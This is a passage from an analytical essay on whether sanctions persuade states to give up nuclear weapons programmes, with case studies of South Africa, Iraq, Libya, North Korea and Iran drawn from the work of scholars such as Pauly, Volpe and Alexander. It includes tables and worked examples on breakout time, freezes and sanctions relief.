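Pauly is more optimistic than Miller about coercing states that already have nuclear programmes. He finds that the target conceded in 15 of 21 attempts (71%), whereas the count from Miller's book was three successes in 22. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counts. Pauly includes military threats and accepts any nuclear concession, even a temporary one such as admitting inspectors. He also counts South Africa's disarmament, although he attributes it mainly to other causes.

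### South Africa: one set of sanctions for two demands

South Africa turned a project on explosives for mining into a secret weapons programme in 1974. Over the next two years, Angola and Mozambique became independent of Portugal, and Cuban troops entered the war in Angola against South Africa. Because South Africa refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor and refused to refund what South Africa had already paid.

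Other governments were meanwhile penalising South Africa for apartheid. In June 1977 the IAEA's board took away the seat South Africa had held since 1957 as the continent's most advanced nuclear state. The board declared in its resolution that the apartheid regime could not represent Africa. South African officials began to see the nuclear and racial disputes as a single campaign against them.

In July, Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and in August the Soviet government told the United States. The American ambassador warned the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a test would have "the most serious consequences" for relations. France threatened to withhold fuel from a South African power station. When Botha's officials asked for proof, the Americans offered photographs. Prime Minister John Vorster then cancelled the test,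 and President Carter wrote on a memorandum that the South Africans could lie about their plans if they needed to save face.

This was the clearest success of sanctions against South Africa's programme, and it was a success of deterrence. The demand was narrow, the test had not taken place, and South Africa gave up nothing it had built. The wider demand, that it join the treaty and open all its nuclear sites to inspection, failed. Andre Buys, who later led a group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled thinking, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Waldo Stumpf, a leading nuclear scientist, wrote that signing the treaty without political reform at home would not have won South Africa acceptance. By the end of 1979, South Africa had completed its first nuclear device.

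President Reagan had a chance to separate the two demands. In May 1981 he indicated to Botha that he would not press for majority rule. But he also stopped pressing South Africa to join the treaty, after Botha told him that speculation about a South African bomb was a valuable deterrent. So nobody found out whether South Africa would have traded its bomb for relief while keeping apartheid. Botha's answer complicates Pauly's argument by suggesting that South Africa refused partly because it valued the weapon, and not only because it expected no relief.

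Congress again combined the nuclear and political demands in 1986, when it overrode Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which also banned nuclear cooperation until South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American envoy told Botha that year that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. The act's five conditions for relief covered political prisoners, the state of emergency, banned parties, racial laws and talks on democracy. None concerned nuclear weapons, so South Africa could have hoped to recover at most its nuclear trade by disarming.

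Sanctions hurt South Africa's economy, but the country kept building nuclear weapons. Between 1975 and 1991 its economy grew by about 1.6% a year and its population by 3%. A cabinet committee met in September 1985 to reconsider the programme under this pressure, and kept the plan for seven bombs.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided to concede on both apartheid and nuclear weapons. By the end of June 1991 his government had dismantled its six nuclear weapons. South Africa ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions the same day. South Africa had met the last of the five political conditions for lifting them the month before, so the timing alone does not show that the nuclear concession brought the relief.

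Sanctions were probably not the main reason for the disarmament either. An agreement in December 1988 provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola, and Soviet power was fading, so South Africa had less need of the bomb for protection. White rule was also about to end. Pauly thinks the government's wish not to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government is enough to explain the decision. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the capability's value to those deciding whether to keep it had fallen sharply and would soon have been negative.

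In *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons*, Alexander (2012) concludes from South Africa, Iraq and Libya that sanctions are a useful tool against proliferation. In South Africa, they may have worked by helping to end apartheid. De Klerk told his cabinet in December 1989 that white South Africans could hold out for another ten or fifteen years under sanctions and violence, but that it was better to negotiate before they were forced to. If sanctions helped persuade him to end white rule, they also helped remove the government's reason for keeping the bomb.

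South African officials still feared what would happen if they confessed, because they had watched inspectors destroy equipment in Iraq and expected similar treatment. They declared their stock of highly enriched uranium, the material in the bombs, but did not say they had made it into weapons, and the inspectors did not ask. De Klerk admitted to the six bombs only in March 1993.

The IAEA could not confirm until 2010 that no significant amount of South Africa's uranium was missing, because staff had to open and measure every drum of waste. The work was slow even though South Africa was cooperating by then and uranium can be weighed. Inspectors checking whether a government had deleted an AI model would have no such material to measure.

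### Iraq: compliance that nobody could see

After the war, the United Nations kept the trade sanctions it had imposed on Iraq over Kuwait, but the Security Council made a more explicit offer than South Africa ever received. Resolution 687, of April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and provided for sanctions to end once the Council accepted that Iraq had complied. A new UN commission and the IAEA would verify this. The ceasefire also depended on compliance, so Iraq risked renewed war as well as lost trade if it refused.

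Saddam ordered the secret destruction of his banned weapons that year. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. His advisers feared that admitting to more would give the United States a pretext for attack. They also expected a short inspection that would find nothing.

Because of the secrecy, Iraq could not prove that it had complied. A 2004 CIA review quoted by Pauly found that Iraq had destroyed or dismantled most of its undeclared items in 1991, along with the records that could have confirmed their destruction or dismantling. Iraqi engineers stripped a laboratory that had worked on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, then removed the topsoil and built a replica with no traces of uranium. Iraq also hid the records of how it had used and destroyed its missile propellant, because they would have shown that it had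 made some of the propellant itself.

Inspectors kept catching Iraq in lies, and each time it admitted a little more. American officials called this "cheat and retreat". A government still hiding weapons would have behaved in much the same way, so the inspectors had good reason to suspect Iraq of this. Lifting the sanctions then would have meant trusting a government that had repeatedly deceived them.

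Iraq did make some concessions in the hope of relief. In November 1993, after refusing for two years, it accepted long-term monitoring of its industry. The sanctions stayed, and the following autumn Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to create a crisis that might force the Security Council to lift them. He hoped to exploit a split between France and Russia, which wanted to ease the sanctions in steps as Iraq complied, and the United States and Britain, which insisted on complete disarmament first. Partial compliance therefore brought Iraq no relief, just as a nuclear concession alone would have brought South Africa little.

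In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors about biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. The government assumed he had revealed everything he knew, so it packed boxes of weapons documents into a henhouse on a farm he owned and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose its weapons programs. The Iraqis had feared that a fuller confession would make UN officials more suspicious, and at the time it did, because the new information showed how much Iraq had hidden from them.

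American policy then removed much of Iraq's remaining incentive to comply. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and she called for a successor to Saddam's government. In October 1998 Congress made removing that government official American policy. Saddam described his choice to advisers as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He had stopped cooperating with the inspectors that August, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December.

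Albright's statement meant that *r*, the chance of sanctions relief after compliance in the earlier model, was close to zero. Tighter sanctions could not have given Iraq more reason to comply, because they would have hurt it equally whether it complied or refused.

The American statements do not explain all of Iraq's defiance. In a recording from August 1991, four months after Resolution 687, Saddam complained that he had received "not even a piece of bread" for giving up his weapons. Iraq was then still hiding most of what it had done, so the sanctions were not yet continuing despite any compliance that outsiders could see. Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraqi officials were afraid to make new disclosures, even authorised ones, in case they angered Saddam.

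Some analysts believe Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons. Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the recordings. Shortly before inspections ended, Saddam told his own advisers that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

In November 2002, with an American invasion looming, Iraq let inspectors return. Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain this, since Saddam had little reason to think that readmitting them would save him. A severe enough threat may therefore win a concession without much assurance, at least when the target has little to give up. Iraq had no banned weapons left, and invasion might still have been avoidable. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

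Iraq did disarm, so coercion did not simply fail there. Sanctions contributed to the disarmament, but so did Iraq's defeat in war, the bombing of its nuclear sites and the threat of more fighting. The bombing also left Iraq with less of a nuclear programme to give up.

### Libya: separate demands and private proof

Libya had much less to give up than South Africa. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, started a weapons programme in 1970 and tried to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan and India. Later he turned to the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Libya also received warhead designs.

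Libya had no weapon. It had one working group of nine centrifuges and two larger, unfinished groups, and in 2002 it tested centrifuges without uranium in them. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the project was closer to a plan than a programme. Pauly replies that Libya's leaders believed they were a few years from a bomb, and that this belief is what matters for bargaining. Even so, like South Korea and Taiwan before it, Libya had only an expensive, unfinished project to surrender.

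The United States imposed comprehensive sanctions on Libya in 1986 over terrorism and other disputes. The United Nations added its own in 1992 to make Libya hand over the two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Pauly argues that until the late 1990s, the main obstacle was that Washington wanted Qaddafi gone, which no promise of sanctions relief could make him accept.

The August 1998 offer that secured the suspects' handover covered only the UN sanctions, while the American ones stayed tied to Libya's weapons programmes. The UN suspended its sanctions when Libya handed over the men in April 1999. Alexander dates the last phase of American sanctions from 1999 to 2004, the year after Libya agreed to disarm. Relief therefore came in two parts, and Libya could see its opponents keep the first promise before it had to rely on the second.

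Separating the demands did not by itself stop Libya's weapons programmes. Secret talks with the United States and Britain began in May 1999 and resumed in October 2001 after a long pause. The Americans repeated that their sanctions would end if Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya made its large payment to Khan at about the same time.

In early 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons, and negotiations began in March, before the invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush gave the task to the CIA and kept it secret from most of his government. The negotiators left out John Bolton, a senior official known for his hard line on Libya, and did not tell Israel. Either might have tried to stop a deal. The Libyans still worried that the talks were a trap, and several months of meetings achieved little.

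In October American and British intelligence diverted a ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Bolton planned to announce the seizure, but the White House kept it secret, and the negotiators showed the evidence to Libya's intelligence chief in private. Within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts. Its officials still claimed the programme was for nuclear power, so in November the negotiators shared a recording of Khan. On 19 December Libya announced that it would disarm.

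Seif al-Islam later said that the quiet handling of the seizure convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* makes a similar argument about Qaddafi and Saddam. Each conceded more once he knew what his opponents had already discovered, which suggests that he feared giving them new evidence more than he feared looking weak. This is only limited evidence against Sechser's emphasis on reputation, because Libya could admit things in private without looking weak to anyone else.

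### What decided the Libyan case

The Bush administration credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision to disarm. During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney pointed out that Libya's announcement had come five days after American forces captured Saddam. The capture can't have started the process, because talks had already been under way for nine months. According to Pauly, Qaddafi was ready to disarm before the capture, but the television pictures of Saddam made him hesitate until the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned him.

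The threat of war is harder to dismiss as a reason for Libya's decision. Libya made its approach as American forces gathered around Iraq, and Qaddafi wondered publicly whether his country would be the next target. Pauly counters that American threats had also become more credible after the September 2001 attacks, and that Libya had responded then by buying more equipment. But an actual invasion may have frightened Qaddafi more than warnings did.

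Sanctions explain why Qaddafi wanted a deal better than they explain its timing. They had deprived the oil industry of investment, and by 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. But Libya had been under American sanctions for two decades without giving up its weapons programme. Alexander finds that sanctions are more useful when the target is assured of its security, and that threats to overthrow its government give its leaders a reason to keep their weapons. His view here is close to Pauly's, but he gives sanctions more of the credit.

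The seizure of the BBC China fits several explanations. It reassured Libya in the way that Pauly describes, but it also took away equipment and revealed that foreign intelligence services had penetrated Khan's network. Libya could no longer expect to finish its plant in secret, so the programme was worth less. The record does not show how much of Qaddafi's decision came from greater trust and how much from having less to lose. Sanctions and fear of attack probably led him to negotiate, and careful diplomacy helped to keep him negotiating.

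### The promise after 2011

In 2011 the United States and its NATO allies backed the rebels who overthrew Qaddafi. Pauly regards this as a breach of the 2003 bargain. Early in the talks that led to that bargain, the Libyans had asked for non-aggression pacts, and the negotiators had replied that Libya had to disarm before it could receive any guarantees.

A promise not to attack is harder to keep than a promise to lift sanctions. A sender can lift sanctions within months, and the target can see it happen. A promise not to attack has no end date and has to hold under later leaders and in unforeseen crises. The United States had kept its promise of sanctions relief to Libya for years before it broke its promise not to attack. A government that built a bomb for protection will care most about safety from attack.

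Nobody can know whether Libya would have had a working bomb by 2011, or whether one would have saved Qaddafi. But a government under sanctions that suspects it would have will see disarmament as riskier, because it has to allow for an attack years after the sanctions end.

Iran still reached a deal with the United States after Qaddafi's fall. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites this as evidence that careful assurances can overcome a bad reputation. But Iran agreed only to limit its nuclear programme, whereas Libya gave its programme up.

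## North Korea: freeze, dismantlement and the race to a first test

Libya gave up its programme before it had built a bomb. North Korea had one small working reactor in 1994 and about 60 warheads by 2026. The United States made demands of it at most stages in between, ranging from a freeze to complete dismantlement, so the case shows how one government's answer changed as it had more to give up.

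### What the 1994 agreement froze

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and started a small reactor at Yongbyon the next year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly one bomb. American satellites also detected a plant for separating plutonium and two much larger reactors under construction. Inspections began only in 1992 and raised doubts about how much plutonium North Korea had already made in secret.

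In 1993 North Korea announced that it would expel the inspectors and leave the treaty. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the Clinton administration threatened to seek UN sanctions before former president Jimmy Carter intervened. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

North Korea agreed to shut the reactor and the separation plant and to stop building the larger reactors. In return, an international consortium would supply two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making bombs, by 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, describes the oil as compensation for the energy lost to the freeze. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, also lists formal assurances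 that the United States would not threaten or use nuclear weapons.

The agreement put off the harder demands for at least five years: dismantling the facilities, inspecting suspected waste sites and removing the reactor's used fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

The freeze lasted eight years. In that time the small reactor alone could have made 48 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about seven bombs, using the amount per bomb that American officials assumed for South Korea's planned plant. The two unfinished reactors would have had ten and forty times its generating capacity.

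North Korea continued work that the freeze did not cover. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a dissertation on how states bargain with nuclear programmes, argues that the agreement gave North Korea room to develop long-range missiles and uranium enrichment. Enrichment offered a second route to a bomb, and North Korea pursued it secretly, in violation of its pledge. The United States also fell behind on its commitments. Oil arrived late and the new reactors were far behind schedule, partly because Republicans in Congress opposed the deal.

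### From the freeze to the first test

The agreement collapsed after the enrichment programme came to light in 2002. The United States had the oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors and began reopening its plutonium facilities. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, citing the oil cutoff as one of its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

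The agreement had postponed the removal of the used fuel, so 8,000 fuel rods were still at Yongbyon. In April 2003 North Korea claimed to have extracted the plutonium from all of them. Squassoni (2003) estimated in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* that this was enough plutonium for five or six weapons, beyond the one or two that North Korea might already have had. American officials could not confirm the claim at first but later concluded that it was probably true of most or all of the rods.

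The Bush administration wanted North Korea to dismantle both its plutonium and its uranium programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), its strategy was to offer nothing in return until North Korea took visible steps to dismantle them and made concessions on other military issues. In December 2003 North Korea offered another freeze. A U.S. Senate staff delegation went to discuss the offer, and Siegfried Hecker, a scientist travelling with it, confirmed that the Yongbyon reactor was running normally. A new freeze would have been worth less than the 1994 freeze, since North Korea could have kept the plutonium it had just extracted.

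In September 2005, talks among North Korea, the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea produced a joint statement on phased denuclearization. The United States declared that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. But according to *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020), the talks stalled as North Korea objected to American sanctions on Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau accused of laundering North Korean money. Although the sanctions formally concerned money laundering, North Korea may have taken them as a sign that nuclear concessions would not end the financial pressure.

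North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. On 14 October the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, imposing a range of sanctions and demanding that North Korea rejoin the Non-Proliferation Treaty and abandon its weapons verifiably and permanently. The Council was now seeking to fully reverse a program that had already produced a bomb.

### Did the pressure speed up the bomb?

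Sanctions give a target a reason to rush to build a bomb only in some circumstances. The target might expect sanctions to cut off the parts it needs, or see them as a sign that an attack is coming. It might also think the sender will offer better terms once the bomb exists.

The strongest evidence that pressure sped up North Korea's programme is the restart at Yongbyon, which came within weeks of the oil cutoff. But North Korea had been receiving the oil in return for keeping the reactor shut, so it would have had reason to restart once the oil stopped, even without any new penalty. The enrichment programme is evidence against the claim, because North Korea pursued it while the oil was still arriving. Nearly four years passed between the restart and the test. Technical problems may explain some of that time, but North Korea also spent part of it negotiating.

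North Korea's interest in the bomb is also much older than the sanctions. Volpe traces it to the American atomic bombing of Japan and the devastation of the Korean War. He adds that Kim Il Sung, the country's first leader, set out to build a complete nuclear fuel industry in the 1970s, after South Korea admitted to its own secret weapons programme. When the Soviet Union collapsed, North Korea lost an ally and its supply of cheap energy.

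Volpe believes North Korea delayed building weapons in the 1990s for two reasons. A deal protected Yongbyon from attack while work continued elsewhere, and the aid helped the government keep the support of its military and political elite. Several former American officials told him that the North Koreans had wanted to keep the option of building a bomb and be paid for giving it up.

No archive comparable to Saddam Hussein's recordings is available to show why North Korea wanted a bomb. Its government has cited Libya as a warning against disarming, which fits a desire for protection, but a government holding out for larger concessions could say the same thing. The record supports only the conclusion that pressure probably affected when North Korea resumed making plutonium, but that it did not create the wish for a bomb.

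### When a nuclear programme is worth most in a bargain

A state close to building a bomb can make compellent threats of its own by demanding concessions in exchange for not building it. Volpe argues that this leverage peaks when the state first operates an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and then falls. As the state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more believable, but its promise not to becomes less believable.

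Early on, a freeze and inspections may be enough to make a state's promise not to build a bomb believable, because if it cheated it would still need a long time to make one, and other states could respond. Once it can produce a bomb's worth of material quickly, other states will want it to give up much of what it has built. By then its own officials are also less willing to agree, because engineers have learned to run the plants, each new plant makes the others more useful, and the careers of officers and politicians depend on the programme.

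Volpe applies the argument to three moments in North Korea's history:

- In 1993 North Korea could make a moderate threat but offered only a weak promise, and the talks went nowhere.
- In 1994 it made the same threat with a stronger promise, and received the Agreed Framework. Its need for imported energy made the promise more believable, because the United States could punish cheating by stopping the oil.
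- In 2006 it had plutonium and a tested device but offered only a weak promise, and received sanctions.

The argument also helps explain why the next deal failed. In February 2007 the United States proposed that North Korea disable its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in stages, with rewards at each stage. Disabling the facilities meant removing or damaging equipment so that they would take longer to restart. North Korea took some of the early steps in 2007–08 but did not complete the plan. A former senior American official told Volpe that North Korea seemed to decide "the juice was not worth the squeeze".

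Volpe classes the 1994 promise as strong although North Korea broke it, so "strong" has to mean that American officials found the promise convincing at the time. The case therefore shows that a state can win concessions for restraint at an early stage, but not that the other side gets all the restraint it bargained for. Volpe also recognises that a state with an advanced programme can still reach a deal if it accepts burdensome limits, as Iran did in its interim freeze of 2013.

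### Hanoi: part of Yongbyon for most of the sanctions

The Security Council greatly increased the pressure in 2016 and 2017. It banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron and other goods, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The United States also blacklisted major North Korean banks. In 2017 North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test and its first test of an intercontinental missile.

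President Trump and Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, met in Singapore in June 2018. Kim paused his missile tests and reaffirmed a commitment to work towards denuclearization, but gave no timetable or list of what he would give up. When they met again in Hanoi in 2019, he offered to close some facilities at Yongbyon if the United Nations removed the sanctions that limited North Korea's trade. According to Mint's *How Kim Jong Un gets away with building nukes and ghosting Trump*, the Americans wanted him to freeze all his nuclear and missile programmes and then agree on a route to full denuclearization. Kim was so confident of a deal that he had brought a television crew to record it, but Trump left early without one.

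Kim had 20 to 30 warheads by then. Closing part of Yongbyon would have slowed production of material for more warheads without removing any existing warheads or missiles. In return, he was asking for most of the sanctions relief he needed. If, to use invented numbers, all the sanctions cost North Korea 12 units and the trade restrictions accounted for 9 of them, lifting those restrictions in exchange for part of Yongbyon would have left the United States with sanctions worth only 3 units to bargain for the warheads, the missiles and every other plant.

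The American proposal had the opposite problem. Kim would have had to freeze everything while much of the relief still depended on later steps and on an American government that had long demanded complete disarmament. If he gave up the weapons and the relief never came, he would have lost his protection and his bargaining power. The two sides therefore disagreed about the order of concessions as well as their size.

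A smaller exchange might have been possible. Millar and colleagues cite work by Thomas Biersteker and David Lanz on ways to relax enforcement or suspend particular trade restrictions temporarily. Suspension would have given Kim some relief without ending the sanctions for good. If the Security Council had instead formally lifted them and Kim had then cheated, China or Russia could have vetoed a resolution to restore them.

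### Russia and the loss of UN monitoring

The sanctions had weaknesses before Hanoi. China enforced them loosely, while North Korea used front companies and stole money by hacking. They weakened further after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and needed ammunition. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that between September 2023 and April 2026 North Korea supplied large quantities of artillery shells and hundreds of short-range missiles, and received drone and missile technology in return.

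In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions for 15 years, and the panel disbanded the following month. The sanctions remained in force. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October, but it works outside the United Nations and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's September 2026 report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, covers the workers whom other countries should have sent home by 2019. In a joint statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the governments estimate that these workers' labour earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Between 15,000 and 30,000 of them were in Russia. Some were building military drones, as The Insider's *Russia employs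 thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* also reports.

Other trade has grown too. North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of banned coal in 2025 and imported more than seven times the permitted amount of refined oil, according to South Korean intelligence estimates released by an opposition lawmaker and reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). A Seoul human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. The loss of the UN panel probably made such trade easier, but smuggling was already extensive before 2024, which suggests that monitoring alone would not have stopped it.

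These changes have made sanctions relief less valuable to Kim than it was in Hanoi. A South Korean official quoted in *Trump wants another Kim summit, but 3 hurdles stand in way* (Bahk, 2026) said North Korea's negotiating position had changed considerably since Hanoi. In a February 2026 speech, Kim said the United States could coexist peacefully with North Korea if it accepted his nuclear programme.

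Mint reports that in the autumn of 2026 American officials considered a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor call for it to dismantle its weapons. In return, they would have sought limits on nuclear and missile tests. The United States would not accept Kim's conditions for a meeting, and as of November the two leaders had not met again. An administration official denied that anyone had tried to arrange a meeting, and the White House said its goal was still denuclearization.

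| Date | American demand | What North Korea had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Freeze plutonium production, dismantle later | A small reactor, a separation plant and perhaps one or two bombs | Eight-year freeze, with secret work on uranium |
| 2003 | Begin dismantling before any reward | Fuel rods with plutonium for five or six more bombs | Refusal, then a test in 2006 |
| 2007–08 | Disable Yongbyon in stages | A tested device and more plutonium | Some early steps |
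| 2019 | Freeze everything, then disarm | 20 to 30 warheads and long-range missiles | A partial offer and no deal |
| 2026 (considered) | Limit nuclear and missile tests | About 60 warheads | No meeting |

### The dispute over freezes

Supporters of a freeze argue that it limits the danger on terms North Korea might accept. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, has said that a freeze should be the immediate goal of negotiations. Millar and colleagues agree, and propose easing sanctions in return for a verified halt to tests of nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, while keeping complete denuclearization as the ultimate aim.

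Critics reply that a freeze rewards a promise and leaves the capability in place. Their best example is the 8,000 fuel rods, which North Korea kept for eight years while it received oil. It claimed to have extracted the plutonium within months of ending the deal. American negotiators later took the opposite approach and routinely told the North Koreans that nothing was possible without denuclearization.

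But the critics also have to show that the United States could have got more by insisting on dismantlement. When it did insist, after 2002, it got neither dismantlement nor a freeze, and North Korea gained enough plutonium for several more bombs. The eight years without new plutonium from Yongbyon were a gain, although their value depended partly on how the United States used them. The American and allied governments did not deliver the reactors or normal relations that might have given North Korea more reason to keep the agreement.

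The critics' case is stronger against a freeze that covers only tests. North Korea carried out no nuclear tests between 2017 and early 2021, but it kept producing highly enriched uranium, and its arsenal has at least doubled since 2019. A halt to tests can slow the development of new designs, and outsiders can detect a violation, but a government can still build more copies of a design that already works. Limiting that production would require inspectors at the enrichment plants, including any that North Korea has not declared.

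Some former officials now favour limits short of disarmament. Anthony Ruggiero says in The Korea Times' *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit* (2026) that any deal should include verifiable limits on long-range missiles. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser, says in Hindustan Times' *Trump's renewed outreach to Kim Jong Un stalls* that many experts think talks may have to focus on arms control. Whether a peace deal would lead to denuclearization is "a very open question", he says in Newsweek's *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (2026).

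Even a freeze would now be harder to secure in exchange for sanctions relief. In 1994 North Korea badly needed the oil that the United States offered. In 2026 it could get oil from Russia and China, and it was already selling coal, weapons and labour despite sanctions meant to prevent those sales.

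## Iran: limits traded for sanctions relief, and the relief withdrawn

When Iran reached its first nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers in 2013, it had thousands of centrifuges that could make the fuel for a bomb, but it had no bomb. In 2015 it agreed to remove most of them in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew its part of the relief in 2018, and by 2025 Iran was closer to a bomb than it had been before the agreement.

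Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, a level suited to power stations, about 184 other atoms remain for every 7 of uranium-235. At 20% about 28 others remain, at 60% about 5, and at 90%, the usual level for a bomb, about 1. Most of the work therefore comes early. Governments measure the danger by "breakout time", the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the weapon itself takes longer.

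### The interim freeze of 2013

Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States announced an interim nuclear deal on 24 November 2013 (Congressional Research Service, *Interim Agreement on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, 2013). It would last six months, and both sides could renew it. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, installed no more centrifuges, and diluted or converted its uranium enriched to nearly 20%. In return, it could collect $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in instalments and trade more freely in a few goods, such as petrochemicals. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place.

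The deal was mostly a freeze, although the White House claimed in *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program* that it also rolled the programme back "in key respects". That claim was fair for the 20% uranium. The 2013 deal addressed Iran's most dangerous material at the start, whereas the 1994 freeze had left North Korea holding its used fuel. Negotiators extended the 2013 deal twice in 2014, and according to the Arms Control Association each side took on further commitments when they did.

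### What Iran gave up and kept in 2015

Iran and the six powers completed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015. It was a partial rollback.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100, with about 5,060 enriching uranium |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg, at no more than 3.67% |
| Estimated breakout time | Two to three months | At least a year |

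Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium, and filled the core with concrete.

But Iran kept its right to enrich, its main enrichment plant, a limited research programme on better centrifuges, and its engineers' knowledge. It had to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal, but did not have to destroy them. The limits were also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* explains that they would keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, and that the limits on enrichment would begin to expire in January 2026.

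Opponents of the agreement considered these terms its main weakness, because Iran could wait for the limits to lapse and then expand its nuclear program legally. The same terms also protected Iran if the other side broke its promise, because Iran could then take its centrifuges out of storage.

### How the relief worked

Iran had to deliver first. Only after the IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that it had cut back its programme did the other parties lift sanctions, and they did so in different ways:

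- The UN Security Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions, but kept temporary restrictions on arms and missiles.
- The European Union ended its oil embargo and most of its financial sanctions.
- The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for most business with Iran, but largely kept its ban on American companies trading there.

The American part of the relief was the weakest. President Obama waived sanctions laws that Congress was unwilling to repeal, so a later president could restore the sanctions by not renewing the waivers. *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (Rosenberg and Tama, 2019) argues that this limited what Iran would concede, because the administration could not offer complete relief. In 2017 Congress passed another law that required sanctions over Iran's weapons programmes, human rights abuses and support for terrorism.

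Banks and companies also held back from doing business with Iran, so lifting the sanctions brought it less investment than it had expected. A foreign bank could legally lend to many Iranian firms, but it could not send the payments through the American financial system. It also had to make sure its customer had no hidden link to the Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian military force that remained under sanctions and owned businesses across the economy. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking American sanctions, partly through business with Iran.

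An example with invented numbers shows why even a moderate risk of renewed sanctions can stop investment. Suppose a company could build a factory in Iran for 100 and earn 25 a year from it for ten years, a total of 250. If it sees a 20% chance each year that sanctions will return and end the project, it can expect to earn 25 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰), or about 89. This is less than the factory costs, so the company doesn't build it. Iran then receives much less than the agreement provides for, even while every government is complying with it.

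### Snapback and the missing counterpart

The senders had protected themselves against Iranian cheating with a procedure called snapback. The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked a new resolution. Under snapback, a party to the agreement could complain of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief. Any of the three Western permanent members could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions alone.

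Iran had no comparable way to restore its oil sales or investment if a sender broke its promise. The agreement let Iran treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying, but rebuilding a nuclear programme takes time, costs money and risks an attack. Snapback also made the relief less valuable from the start, because it added to the risk companies had to consider.

### The American withdrawal

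President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. He and other critics objected that its limits would expire, that it ignored Iran's missiles and that sanctions relief gave Iran money to arm its allies in the region. They argued that heavier pressure would produce a better deal. Inspectors had found Iran in compliance with the nuclear limits, as Miller notes in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington research institute CNAS.

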